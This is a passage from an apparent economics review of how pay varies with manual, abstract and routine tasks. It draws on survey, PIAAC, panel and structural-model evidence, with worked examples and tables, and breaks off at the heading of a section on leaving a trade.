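With a single task, this means the occupation with the higher return must have the lower intercept. Suppose one occupation pays 1.0 + 0.2s, where s is skill, and another pays 0.4 + 0.5s. The lines cross where 0.3s = 0.6, at a skill of 2. People with less skill choose the first occupation and people with more choose the second. If the second occupation's intercept rose from 0.4 to 1.1, it would pay more at every level of skill and the first would have no workers.

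With several tasks, an occupation can attract people in more ways, but it still can't have both a higher intercept and higher returns to every task than another occupation. One that pays unusually well for physical skill must have a lower intercept than its rivals or a lower return to another task, such as analysis.

### Why physical work can get a negative coefficient

Take two occupations with intercepts of zero. Office work pays 1.0 per unit of analytical skill and 0.1 per unit of physical skill. Building pays 0.2 and 0.4. Physical skill therefore raises pay in both. Four workers choose between them:

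| Analytical skill | Physical skill | Log wage in office work | Log wage in building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.10 | 0.80 | Office work |
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.60 | Office work |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | Building |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.26 | Building |

A survey would record only the wages people actually earn, whose logs are 2.10, 1.10, 0.86 and 1.26. The mean log wage is 1.33, and mean physical skill is 1.75. The products of each worker's deviations from these two means add up to −0.61, and the squared deviations in physical skill add up to 2.75. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of log wages on physical skill of about −0.22.

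Each extra unit of physical skill therefore goes with a wage about 20 percent lower, even though more physical skill would raise any of these workers' pay. The builders earn less on average because they have little analytical skill, and their physical skill doesn't fully make up for it.

Adding analytical skill to the regression solves the problem in this example. The coefficient on physical skill becomes 0.42 and the coefficient on analytical skill is 0.98. The two office workers differ only in analytical skill and the two builders differ only in physical skill, so each coefficient reflects the return in the occupation where that skill is worth most.

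It doesn't always work. Suppose a different group of three has the office worker with skills of 2 and 1, the builder with 0.3 and 3, and a new worker with 1 and 3. The new worker could earn 1.30 in an office and 1.40 in building, and so becomes a builder.

The two builders have the same physical skill, but one has 0.7 more units of analytical skill and a log wage 0.14 higher, which implies a return of 0.2 per analytical unit. Compared with the better-paid builder, the office worker has one more analytical unit, two fewer physical units, and a log wage 0.70 higher. The extra analytical unit accounts for 0.20 of that difference. The other 0.50 has to come from having two fewer physical units, so the coefficient on physical skill is −0.25. The coefficient is negative even though the regression includes analytical skill and physical skill raises pay in both occupations.

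The control fails because the regression allows only one analytical return for everyone, while office work pays five times as much for analysis as building work does. The office worker's high pay then looks like a reward for doing little physical work. Autor and Handel make the general point that if physical skill earns most in occupations where analytical skill earns least, a regression on both can give physical work a negative return that no occupation has.

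### What happens within occupations

In this model, a researcher can avoid the problem by estimating the returns separately for each occupation. The two builders in the table differ by one unit of physical skill and by 0.40 in log wages, which is the return to physical skill in building. If sorting between occupations were the only reason for the negative coefficient in the survey, the returns within occupations should be positive.

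Autor and Handel ran a separate regression for each of the 91 occupations with at least five respondents, and the average return to manual tasks was −0.15. The regression that holds only occupation constant gives the same figure. In the 2009 version, the return to the Things scale was negative in most occupations. A misleading coefficient like the one in the worked example therefore can't be the main explanation for what the survey found, although it is a real risk in this kind of study.

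Autor and Handel admitted in 2009 that this result contradicts a strict reading of their model, in which every return is zero or higher. They thought the most likely reason was that physical work attracts workers who are less skilled in ways the survey didn't measure. For this to explain gaps within an occupation, its less skilled workers must also do more physical work. That seems plausible, since college graduates do less of it than high-school graduates in the same occupation. Controlling for education and background also shrinks the within-occupation coefficient from −0.15 to −0.11, and unmeasured skills could account for some of the remainder.

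They also mentioned missing task measures, employers who don't set wages competitively, and compensating differentials. Compensating differentials are an awkward fit, because extra pay for hard physical work would make the coefficient more positive. They could help explain the estimate only if the less physical jobs in an occupation were the more unpleasant ones.

Another problem is that the survey records how much of the day a person spends on physical work, whereas M in the model is how much physical work the person can do in an hour. A fast bricklayer and a slow one would both answer "almost all". More time on physical tasks also means less time on something else. If a head cook spends half the day planning menus and ordering food, and a line cook in the same occupation code spends nearly all of it at the stove, the wage gap between them partly reflects the value of planning and ordering.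 The abstract scale might miss most of that, because it covers only long documents, mathematics, long problems and supervision.

### How well the sorting model fits

Autor and Handel tested the model in two ways, neither of them demanding. They first compared the estimated intercepts and returns across the 91 occupations. Under the model, these cannot all rise together. Three of the six relationships they examined were negative, and one of those was clearly distinguishable from zero. In that relationship, occupations with higher returns to manual tasks had lower intercepts. They calculated that random numbers would produce at least one clearly negative relationship about 14 percent of the time.

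Part of this relationship may come from estimation error. In an occupation where nearly everyone has an above-average manual score, a fitted line that is too steep by chance will also be too low at a score of zero, which is where the intercept is measured. These errors are likely to be large, because each regression estimated four numbers from about ten people.

The other test is whether people end up in occupations that reward what they are good at. If they do, an extra unit of a task should be worth more in occupations that use a lot of it. This held for routine tasks. For manual tasks, the estimate was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.03, and it fell to 0.01 once the regression included education and background. The survey therefore gives almost no evidence that people are in manual occupations because they are especially good at manual work.

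The model doesn't require workers to be better than average at their own occupation's task. Suppose one occupation rewards only analytical skill, with a return of 0.6, and another rewards only physical skill, with a return of 0.3, and both skills vary equally in the population. If the two skills are unrelated, the people who choose each occupation are better than average at its task. But if the correlation between the skills is above 0.5, the ratio of the two returns, most people with good physical skills also have good analytical skills and choose the analytical occupation because its return is higher. Those in the physical occupation are then below average even at physical work, although they still earn more there than they would in the other occupation. In that case, low pay in manual occupations could reflect lower skill of both kinds.

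Testing that would require measures of what each worker can do, and the survey has only schooling, experience and language. It also has only one interview with each person, so it can't show whether the people who do more physical work in an occupation have always earned less, whatever their tasks. Records that follow the same workers from job to job can show this.

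## Europe and the countries with tested skills

Unlike the Princeton survey, the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tested workers' skills. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the programme. In 2011 and 2012, PIAAC interviewers tested adults aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, and asked about their pay and their tasks at work. Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, used the answers of about 64,000 workers in 21 countries, 17 of them European, to repeat Autor and Handel's regressions with a literacy score added.

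Rohrbach-Schmidt (2019), in *Putting Tasks to the Test: The Case of Germany*, repeated the earlier analyses for 3,048 German employees in 198 detailed occupations, using a survey from the same years. The survey had no skills test but recorded more about workplaces, such as firm size and whether they had recently introduced new technology.

### How the two surveys measure manual work

PIAAC's manual scale combines two questions: how often the job involves working physically for a long period, and how often it involves using skill or accuracy with the hands or fingers. The German scale similarly combines physical strength or great effort with dexterity and manual skill. Skilled handwork therefore counts for about half of each score, whereas the Princeton scale measured only time spent on physical work.

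The abstract scale in PIAAC covers persuading people, negotiating, solving problems that take at least half an hour, reading diagrams or maps, and using advanced mathematics. The routine scale covers how much choice workers have over the order, method, speed and hours of their work, and how often they read instructions.

The routine scale doesn't seem to measure routine work well. Professionals have the highest average score, at 0.14, while machine operators average −0.20 and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, average −0.22. The scale's coefficient in the wage regressions is close to zero, but this is weak evidence about how routine work relates to pay. The German routine scale, which combines short repetitive tasks with a lack of contact with customers and other outsiders, gives a more plausible ranking, in which people without a vocational qualification score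 highest and graduates lowest. Its coefficient is also close to zero.

### The manual coefficient

The table shows how much log hourly pay changes with one standard deviation more manual work. Each row adds controls to the row above.

| Held constant | Princeton survey, United States | PIAAC, 21 countries | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract and routine tasks | −0.19 | −0.125 | −0.12 |
| Education and personal background | −0.11 | −0.075 | −0.08 |
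| Occupation | −0.11 | −0.046 | −0.04 |

The second row also includes the literacy score in PIAAC and workplace characteristics in Germany. In PIAAC, a worker who scores one standard deviation higher on manual tasks earns about 12 percent less than someone with the same abstract and routine scores. The gap is 7 percent between workers who also have similar literacy, education and backgrounds, and 4 to 5 percent if they are also in the same occupation.

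Agasisti and colleagues added the literacy score and the education variables in the same step, so their results don't show how much the score explains by itself. It may explain little, because the coefficient fell by 40 percent in that step and by about as much in the Princeton survey, which had no test. Still, with everything else in the last row held constant, a literacy score one standard deviation higher goes with about 5 percent higher pay.

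Adding occupation shrinks the coefficient much more in PIAAC and Germany than it did in the Princeton survey. The United States coefficient in PIAAC, with all controls, is −0.054, half the Princeton figure for the same country three or four years earlier, so this isn't simply a difference between Europe and America. PIAAC also groups occupations more broadly, which would normally make the coefficient shrink less. The most likely reason is that PIAAC asks about skill with the hands, which employers may reward more than hours spent standing.

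With all controls, the coefficient is negative in all 21 countries. It is most negative in Austria (−0.072), Poland (−0.070) and Germany (−0.065), and closest to zero in Sweden (−0.024). Britain is at −0.040, Japan at −0.037 and Italy at −0.032. The standard errors are mostly around 0.01, so Austria and Sweden clearly differ, but the order of the countries in between means little. Because these are comparisons within occupations, they don't show where the gap between builders and office workers is widest.

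Agasisti and colleagues tried to explain differences between countries only for abstract tasks, which pay more where incomes are more unequal and less where collective agreements cover more workers. The same explanation would probably not work well for manual tasks, since collective agreements cover most employees in both Austria and Sweden.

### What a literacy test leaves out

PIAAC's tests don't measure dexterity, strength or how well someone can hang a door. Agasisti and colleagues got nearly identical results when they used numeracy instead of literacy, but both tests measure cognitive skills. If two electricians have the same literacy score and the faster one earns more, no variable in the data can account for the difference.

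PIAAC therefore can't show what manual skill is worth. Leaving it out also distorts the coefficient on manual tasks:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + r × d

Here r is the return to manual skill, and d is how much more manual skill people have for each extra unit of manual tasks, given the same test score and other controls. With an invented r of 0.10, if d were 0.3, meaning that people who do more manual work are also better at it, the estimate of −0.075 would be 0.03 too high and the true coefficient would be −0.105. If d were −0.3, meaning that they are worse at it, the true coefficient would be −0.045.

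Either is possible, so the remaining gradient is an upper limit on the effect of tasks only if people who do more manual work are worse at it.

Controlling for literacy can also remove too much of the pay gap. The adults who took the test had often been working for decades, and a desk job gives people practice in reading, so some of the difference in scores may result from their work.

### Occupations with the same cognitive content

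The PIAAC results are also evidence on whether occupations pay less because they are manual or because they involve little cognitive work. Agasisti and colleagues ran a regression that included each worker's own task scores and the average scores in the worker's occupation. The sum of the two coefficients is the pay difference between occupations whose average scores differ by one unit. This sum is about 0.40 for abstract tasks (0.073 + 0.322) and about −0.03 for manual tasks (−0.060 + 0.035).

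Low cognitive content therefore accounts for nearly all of the gradient between occupations in the pooled data, as it did when Autor and Handel used O*NET scores. But the manual figure becomes −0.056 when the regression adds personal characteristics, including sex. In Germany, with controls for education, background and workplace, it is −0.08, compared with 0.23 for abstract tasks.

Matysiak, Hardy and van der Velde (2024), in *Structural Labour Market Change and Gender Inequality in Earnings*, found a similar penalty using a different kind of data. They used 2018 pay data reported by employers in 13 European countries (2014 for Britain). Their task scores came from ESCO, a European Union database of the skills that each occupation requires. They sorted nearly all of its roughly 10,000 items into analytical, social, routine and manual groups. The manual items include "transport blood samples"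 and "use firearms". An occupation's manual score depends on how many manual items ESCO lists as essential.

Each additional standard deviation of manual content was associated with wages about 6 percent lower (0.066 log points), holding constant the other task scores, education, age, time with the employer, and several features of the job and firm. In the seven central and eastern European countries with earlier data, this penalty hardly changed between 2002 and 2018, although the analysis used the same task scores for every year.

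### Manual skill in manual occupations

Rohrbach-Schmidt argues that the penalty depends on where people do manual work, and that "manually skilled workers can generate positive returns" in their own fields. The evidence comes from a regression in which the effect of a worker's own manual score can vary with the average score in the occupation:

change in log pay per unit of manual work = −0.04 + 0.03 × occupation's average manual score

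In an occupation with an average manual score of 0, one more unit of manual work goes with about 4 percent lower pay. At an average of 1, pay is only about 1 percent lower. Above about 1.3, an average only the most manual occupations could reach, more manual work goes with higher pay. The main finding is that the penalty shrinks to almost nothing in manual occupations, and there is little evidence of a substantial premium.

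The pattern is the same in PIAAC, where the coefficients are −0.037 and 0.059 instead of −0.04 and 0.03. Craft workers have an average manual score of 0.76, which implies that those who do more manual work than their colleagues earn about 1 percent more. Managers average −0.63, which implies that those who do more manual work than their colleagues earn about 7 percent less.

This is compatible with low pay in manual occupations as a whole. Suppose joiners average 18 euros an hour and insurance clerks average 24. The joiner who spends the most time at the bench might earn 19 euros and the one who spends the least might earn 17, while a clerk who often moves boxes earns less than other clerks. Joiners who do more handwork earn more than other joiners, but even the highest-paid joiner earns less than the average clerk. In the Roy model, joinery would have a relatively high return to manual skill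 but a low intercept.

Rohrbach-Schmidt's explanation is that manual skills in Germany are tied to particular occupations. Mechanics and carpenters train under a fixed curriculum, and employers reserve the jobs for people with the right certificate. A carpenter's skill is therefore valuable in carpentry but worth little elsewhere. The supporting evidence is that differences between occupations account for 47 percent of the variation in manual tasks, compared with 38 percent for abstract tasks and 35 percent for routine ones. After allowing for education, background and workplace, the manual share is still 42 percent, while the abstract share falls to 23 percent.

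The certificate explanation doesn't fit the comparison between countries well. If it were right, the penalty should shrink most in countries with strong apprenticeship systems. In PIAAC, the figure corresponding to 0.03 is 0.033 in Germany and 0.034 in Austria, but 0.113 in Britain and 0.210 in the United States, where far fewer manual jobs require a formal apprenticeship. A simpler explanation is that manual tasks mean different things in different occupations. An office worker who does a lot of physical work may have a junior job, while physical work is a normal part of any joiner's job.

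The German sample also leaves out people whose highest qualification is a further-training degree, including master craftsmen. Master craftsmen are among the most skilled manual workers in the country, so their absence may make manual skill look less valuable than it is.

The pay penalty within occupations doesn't seem to arise because supervisors do less manual work than the people they manage. German supervisors scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on manual tasks than comparable workers in the same occupation, and the wage regressions control for supervisory status.

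### Women and men

Studies that estimate the pay penalty for manual work separately by sex disagree about whether women or men lose more. Matysiak and colleagues found a larger penalty for women than for men in Europe. Casabianca, Lo Turco and Pigini (2020), in *Equal Pay for Equal Task*, reanalysed the Princeton survey and found a smaller penalty for women. The table uses preliminary figures for 1,185 workers that Lo Turco, Casabianca and Pigini (2017) presented at a conference in *Equal pay for equal task*.

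*Revisiting Occupational Segregation and the Valuation of Women's Work* (Liepmann and Hegewisch 2026), written for the Institute for Women's Policy Research, uses 573,030 American survey responses from 2015 to 2024. Its manual score is based on two O*NET abilities, coordinating several limbs and coordinating the whole body. Each figure below is the change in log pay associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in manual work.

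| Data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Matysiak and colleagues, 13 European countries | −0.080 | −0.054 |
| Lo Turco and colleagues, across occupations | −0.096 | −0.183 |
| Lo Turco and colleagues, within occupations | −0.086 | −0.148 |
| Liepmann and Hegewisch, United States | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The difference between women and men is uncertain in every case. In Europe, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise about one time in eight if there were no true difference. In the Princeton data, the difference is only about twice its standard error across occupations and is less certain within them. Neither of Liepmann and Hegewisch's estimates is distinguishable from zero.

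Differences in how manual work is measured may explain part of the disagreement. On the Princeton scale, which counts standing as physical work, the average woman scored only 0.09 standard deviations below the average man. In the ESCO scores, women's occupations were 0.23 standard deviations less manual than those of men with similar education and jobs. But measurement can't be the whole explanation. Casabianca, Lo Turco and Pigini's *Women at work. A task analysis of the gender wage gap* used O*NET scores and a much larger American survey, and it also found that the pay gap between women and men narrows as work becomes more manual.

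Liepmann and Hegewisch hold cognitive and social skills constant and find no penalty for manual work in the United States, as Autor and Handel do with O*NET scores. In the PIAAC data, however, American workers earned much less in occupations with a high average manual score, even compared with people who had the same scores for their own tasks. The scales again differ in what they count as manual, and the choice of measure seems to matter at least as much as the choice of country.

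### How the mix of women and men affects the gradient

Men hold a larger share of manual jobs and earn more on average, which partly hides the manual penalty when researchers pool both sexes. Liepmann and Hegewisch's figures for broad sectors show how strong this can be:

| Sector | Share of women | Manual score | Four years of college | Average annual pay (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care services | 75% | 0.58 | 59% | 62,173 |
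| Business services | 47% | 0.43 | 56% | 83,259 |
| Other services | 49% | 0.87 | 25% | 48,222 |
| Outside services | 24% | 1.21 | 27% | 70,819 |

Jobs outside services, in industries such as construction and manufacturing, are about twice as manual as care work, which here includes teaching and health care. The share of workers who are college graduates is also less than half as large as in care work. Yet annual earnings are about 14 percent higher, which may be partly due to longer hours.

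Both men and women also earn less in occupations with more women. Liepmann and Hegewisch found that, among workers of the same sex with similar education and hours, pay was about 11 percent lower in an occupation that is 75 percent female than in one that is 25 percent female. A manual occupation with few women therefore has higher average pay because more of its workers are men and because both its men and its women earn more.

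If half of all workers are women and their occupations are on average 0.227 standard deviations less manual than men's, the share of men rises by 0.25 × 0.227, or about 0.057, for each standard deviation of manual intensity. In Liepmann and Hegewisch's regression, men earn 0.127 log points more than similar women, and going from an all-female to an all-male occupation adds 0.242. By this rough calculation, the larger share of men in more manual occupations would raise average earnings there by 0.057 × (0.127 + 0.242), or about 0.021 log points, for each standard deviation of manual intensity.

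On these figures, a regression that left out sex would estimate a true manual coefficient of −0.066 as −0.045. The difference of 0.021 is tiny compared with the 0.57 log gap in American earnings between the 25th and 75th percentiles of relative manual intensity, but it is large enough to hide a small penalty for manual work among occupations with the same cognitive content. Matysiak and colleagues controlled for the share of women in each occupation, while Liepmann and Hegewisch's estimates of the return to manual skill did not, which may be one reason why only the European study found a penalty.

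## The same workers followed from job to job

Literacy and numeracy tests don't measure dexterity, reliability or many other things that employers pay for. Comparing the same worker's pay in different jobs avoids some of this problem. If a man drives a van one year and schedules deliveries the next, his upbringing, schooling and temperament are the same in both years, so they can't explain a change in his pay.

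### How worker fixed effects work

Suppose a removals firm has two jobs, loading vans and dispatching them, and the data cover four workers for two years. The table gives each worker's job and the logarithm of their hourly pay.

| Worker | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Dispatching, 3.40 | Dispatching, 3.40 |
| Sam | Loading, 2.70 | Loading, 2.70 |
| Carla | Loading, 2.95 | Dispatching, 3.05 |
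| Dev | Dispatching, 3.05 | Loading, 2.95 |

Average log pay is 3.225 in dispatching and 2.825 in loading, a gap of 0.40. But Carla's log pay rose by only 0.10 when she moved from loading to dispatching, and Dev's fell by only 0.10 when he moved the other way.

A regression with worker fixed effects gives each worker a separate intercept:

w_it = a_i + b·m_it + e_it

Here w_it is worker i's log wage in year t, m_it is the manual score of the worker's job (1 for loading and 0 for dispatching), and e_it is chance variation. The intercept a_i captures the effect of everything about the worker that stays the same. In practice, the researcher subtracts each worker's average log wage and manual score from that worker's yearly values. Carla and Dev both have an average log wage of 3.00. Their log wages are 0.05 above that average in dispatching and 0.05 below it in loading, so b is −0.10. Ruth's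 and Sam's wages and scores never differ from their averages, so they don't affect b.

A quarter of the gap therefore appears when people switch jobs, and the other 0.30 comes from lasting differences between workers. The estimate depends entirely on Carla and Dev. Sam might gain more or less than Carla did if he became a dispatcher.

### American workers from 2003 to 2013

Ross (2014), in *Skill biased technical change*, applied this method to 94,636 Americans aged 25 to 55 in the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which interviews the same people every four months for about four years. Ross matched their jobs to task scores from 17 successive releases of O*NET, so a worker's scores could change even if the worker stayed in the same occupation.

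The manual score uses the same items as Autor and Handel's O*NET score, so it leaves out repetitive and machine-paced handwork. The coefficient on the separate routine score is close to zero throughout. Each figure below is the change in hourly pay, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in one task score when the others are held constant. Ross ran every regression twice, once with finer occupation groups and once with coarser ones.

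| Held constant | Abstract, finer groups | Manual, finer groups | Manual, coarser groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other task scores only | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Education, age, sex and race | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Worker | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Worker and occupation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Controlling for education and personal background removes 29 percent of the abstract coefficient. Worker fixed effects remove another 55 percent, and occupation effects remove the remaining 16 percent. A similar breakdown would mean little for the manual coefficient, which is always within 0.02 of zero in the finer groups. As in Autor and Handel's regressions with O*NET scores, there was no penalty for manual work to explain after accounting for abstract tasks.

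Two occupations can differ in relative manual intensity because one is a standard deviation lower on abstract tasks and a standard deviation higher on manual tasks. In the pooled data, workers in the more manual occupation earn 0.54 standard deviations less. When the same person moves between the two, the difference is 0.10, a little under a fifth as much. If the same share applied to the log gap of 0.57 between the 25th and 75th percentiles, about 0.11 would remain, or 10 percent lower pay. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.57 also reflects differences in hours.

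The units are also uncertain. Ross describes the outcome as hourly pay in the pooled regressions and as the logarithm of hourly pay in the others. The pooled regressions probably use the logarithm too, because 0.56 standard deviations of hourly pay in this sample would be about 30 dollars, twice the average wage.

Ross also compared each person's earnings only across their time with the same employer. The abstract coefficient was then 0.05 and the manual coefficient −0.04, the largest manual penalty in any of these regressions. Promotion is a likely reason. A warehouse worker who becomes a supervisor spends less time moving goods and gets a pay rise, but the rise may reward several years of good work as well as the new duties.

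### When an occupation's scores change

With worker and occupation effects together, the regression tests whether loaders' pay changes when O*NET revises the scores for loading, and no longer uses the average difference between loading and dispatching. Ross found no such change over this decade, and suggested that employers may be reluctant to cut the pay of existing staff, so new technology affects who keeps a job more than what the job pays.

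Measurement error could also produce a result of zero. If errors in the scores are random, they shrink a coefficient as follows:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the true scores and N is the variance of the errors. If V is 1 across occupations and N is 0.1, the estimate is 91 percent of the true coefficient. But a change in a score contains the errors of both the old and new ratings, so N becomes 0.2. The true changes over a few years might have a variance of only 0.05, in which case the estimate would be 20 percent of the true coefficient.

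The errors in O*NET's revisions are probably not small. Roncone (2024), in *Labour Market Dynamics in the Twenty-First Century*, explains that the 2003 database relied mainly on older sources such as the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, while later updates mix answers from workers with those of job experts. A score can therefore change because a different kind of person supplied the rating. Ross also estimated scores for the months between releases by linear interpolation.

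Roncone used only ability ratings, which trained analysts supply throughout, to avoid mixing methods. The study covers 13 cognitive and 10 manual abilities for about 460 occupations, scored separately for 2008 and 2017, and matches the scores to roughly 150,000 to 165,000 workers in each year. At a given cognitive intensity, one standard deviation more manual intensity went with 0.055 higher log pay in 2008 and 0.052 in 2017. Adding controls for schooling, experience, personal background, union coverage and industry reduced both figures to 0.011, or about 1 percent. With the same controls, the cognitive coefficient was much larger, at 0.168 in 2008 and 0.182 in 2017.

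Applying the 2008 scores to the 2017 workers gives a cognitive coefficient of 0.169, which eliminates the rise. Studies that keep old scores could therefore miss a change in how pay varies with cognitive work. However, the 2008 scores come from the 2011 release, and analysts began to see highlighted changes in each occupation's tasks only after that release, so their later ratings may exaggerate change. Roncone also compares different people in the two years, so the higher coefficient could mean that more able workers had moved into occupations whose cognitive content was growing.

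Even if Ross's estimate of zero is right for that decade, it may not hold for longer periods. *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics* found that American workers whose occupations shifted away from routine tasks avoided declines in employment and wages. Ross (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change*, the published version of the earlier study, also let the returns to tasks vary from year to year, because a single coefficient for the whole period can hide a trend. With worker and occupation effects included, ranking ten percentiles higher in routine tasks was associated with 0.09 to 0.35 percent lower pay in 2004 and 0.42 to 2.43 percent lower pay by 2013.

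### Who changes jobs

People rarely change occupations at random. Carla may have become a dispatcher because she had learned to plan routes and was about to get a rise anyway. Worker fixed effects remove lasting differences in ability but not a recent improvement, so her whole rise would be counted as an effect of the new job. In *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, Cortes found strong evidence in American panel data that the workers who leave routine jobs are selected on ability, and that their wages grow faster over the long run.

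One check is to compare moves in each direction. If the jobs themselves cause the pay gap, people who move from loading to dispatching should gain about as much as people who move the other way lose. If the first group gained 0.15 and the second lost 0.02, part of the gain would probably come from workers becoming more skilled or wages rising generally. Layoffs are also useful to study because workers don't choose when their factory closes. In *Formation of Heterogeneous Skills and Wage Growth*, Yamaguchi (2009) reports that Poletaev and Robinson found larger pay losses among displaced workers whose new jobs required a different mix of skills. But laid-off workers may also rush into jobs that suit them poorly, so these losses don't measure the effect of tasks alone either.

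Coding errors push the estimate towards zero. If a coder records a loader as a dispatcher in one interview, the data contain a false switch with no change in pay. In the removals firm, one false switch for every real one would reduce the estimated gap from 0.10 to 0.05.

Workers also tend to move between occupations with similar tasks, according to German research by Gathmann and Schönberg that Ross cites. The American survey follows each household for about four years, and hardly anyone is likely to go from gardening to actuarial work in that time. Estimates based on small changes in task intensity apply to the whole range of occupations only if pay changes with task intensity at the same rate throughout.

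### Cognitive and manual skill over men's careers

Fixed effects treat a worker's skill as constant, but people learn at work. Structural models of careers account for this by estimating equations for learning, job choice and pay together. Yamaguchi (2012), in *Tasks and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, fitted such a model to the wages and occupations of 2,417 American men in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth between 1979 and 2000.

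The task scores come from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. They measure how complex each kind of work is on a scale from 0 to 1, not how much of the day it takes, so a high manual score means skilled handwork. Craft workers such as carpenters and mechanics average 0.82 for manual complexity, which Yamaguchi calls motor complexity. Labourers average 0.46, a little below the average for all occupations.

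Log pay depends on the job's complexity, x, and the worker's skill, s:

log wage = 2.294 + 0.015x_c + (0.646 + 0.108x_c)s_c + 0.106x_m + (0.575 + 0.047x_m)s_m + chance

The subscripts stand for cognitive and manual. Skill is measured in standard deviations of men's skill when they start work, with an average of zero. One more standard deviation of cognitive skill raises log pay by 0.65 in a job at the 10th percentile of cognitive complexity and by 0.74 at the 90th. For manual skill the figures are 0.58 and 0.62. Skill therefore raises pay almost as much in simple jobs as in complex ones, and a skilled man keeps most of his advantage when he changes jobs.

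The effect of a cognitively complex job on a man's pay depends on his cognitive skill, s_c. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of cognitive complexity, with manual complexity unchanged, changes log pay by 0.8 × (0.015 + 0.108s_c). New workers who had attended college averaged 0.498 on cognitive skill, so they would start on about 6 percent more in the more complex job. Those who hadn't finished high school averaged −0.813 and would start on about 6 percent less.

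Complex manual work also raises pay. Yamaguchi calculates that a typical man with ten years' experience and no high-school diploma would lose 12 percent of his pay if he moved from a job at the 90th percentile of manual complexity to one at the 10th. A college-educated man with the same experience would lose 13 percent from the same drop in cognitive complexity.

Yamaguchi does not observe skill directly but infers it from wages and occupations. Two men with the same schooling might start in identical jobs at different wages. If the difference persists, the better-paid man probably started with more skill, but a difference that disappears the next year was probably chance. If two men instead start on the same pay, and one makes cabinets for five years while the other stacks shelves, they may later take the same job. If the former cabinetmaker then earns more, the difference is evidence of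 manual skill that he learned at work. Yamaguchi makes these inferences with a statistical method called the Kalman filter, which updates the estimate of each man's skills every year using his latest wage and occupation. The model also includes tastes and habits, because a man may stay in a job he likes even if another would pay more.

The table shows how much each skill added to log pay over the first ten years of work.

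| Education | Cognitive skill | Manual skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 0.124 | 0.098 | 0.222 |
| High-school diploma | 0.362 | 0.003 | 0.365 |
| At least a year of college | 0.716 | −0.120 | 0.596 |

Manual skill accounts for 44 percent of wage growth among men without a high-school diploma and almost none of it among high-school graduates. College-educated men lose manual skill, which lowers their pay. But the 44 percent figure depends on how Yamaguchi scaled the task scores. When he made them follow a bell curve instead of using percentiles, the share was 30 percent.

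In these estimates, the men with the least schooling start with the most manual skill, at 0.731, compared with −0.448 for those who attended college. This pattern fits sorting by comparative advantage better than the Princeton survey's results did. But Yamaguchi infers a man's manual skill partly from his choice of manual work, so the estimates can't independently confirm that he chose the work because he was skilled at it.

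Differences in how fast people learn are also a problem for fixed effects. In the model, college-educated men's log earnings are 0.460 higher than high-school graduates' after 20 years. The gap would be 0.167 if both groups learned equally fast. Fixed effects would leave much of that growing difference in the data. If fast learners tend to move into cognitive jobs, the estimated effect of those jobs on earnings would include part of it.

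### A younger cohort, with women included

Jung (2024), in *Multidimensional Human Capital and Wage Dynamics*, studied about 4,000 men and women born between 1980 and 1984, leaving out veterans and people with graduate degrees. Jung sorted their occupations into four groups and gave each group O*NET scores for cognitive, manual and interpersonal work. The manual group, which includes construction labourers, carpenters and delivery drivers, scores 1.67 on manual work, compared with 0.40 for white-collar occupations.

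In Jung's model, as in Yamaguchi's, a skill is worth more in an occupation that uses it heavily, and workers learn by using it. Jung infers starting skill from how wages change when workers switch occupations, and learning from wage growth among people who stay in the same kind of occupation. For example, if two people move from manual to white-collar work and one's wage rises much more, that person probably had more cognitive skill to begin with.

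Average log pay rose by 0.32 between the first and tenth years of work. Cognitive learning accounted for 63 percent of the rise, manual learning for 25 percent and interpersonal learning for 9 percent. Changes of occupation accounted for the remaining 3 percent. These are averages over all workers, so they hide how much manual learning matters in manual work. In the model, one year's growth in log pay from a skill is the learning rate times the square of the occupation's score, because the score affects both how quickly the skill grows and how much it is worth. Jung's estimates then imply the following growth in the first year, in percent:

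| Occupation group | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Manual | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| Service | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Technical | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 7.4 |

Manual workers' pay grows more slowly than office workers', but more than twice as fast as that of cashiers, shop assistants and others in the service group. The technical group includes electricians and mechanics, who do a good deal of both cognitive and manual work. The group's figure is probably too high, because Jung found that technical workers' pay grew more slowly than the model predicts.

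The manual learning rate is also the best established of the three, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0101 to 0.0159. The interval is zero to 0.0156 for cognitive learning and zero to 0.0354 for interpersonal learning. Cognitive and interpersonal work tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them raises pay. The split between 63 and 9 percent is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that people learn valuable skills in manual jobs.

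According to Jung, Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020) instead use survey measures as proxies for each worker's initial cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, and study how much is lost when those skills don't match the job. They find that interpersonal skill adjusts more slowly than the other two. Jung objects that such proxies capture general tendencies and may not show how well someone will do a task at work. But Jung's own estimates of starting skill are imprecise and, unlike test scores, depend on which workers later change occupation.

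In Jung's results, the skills workers start with account for 72 percent of the differences in pay that the model can explain ten years into their careers. Skill learned at work accounts for 20 percent, nearly all of it cognitive. This is broadly in line with Ross's finding that most of the pay premium for abstract work disappears when each worker's pay is compared with their own pay at other times.

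Pay isn't the only thing that determines which jobs people take. Jung divides workers into three types by starting skill and estimates that one type would earn about 23 percent more in manual work than in service work at the start of their careers, though the wage estimates have wide margins of error. Workers of this type are still most likely to go into low-paid service work, perhaps because they dislike manual work or can't get it.

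### Leaving a trade

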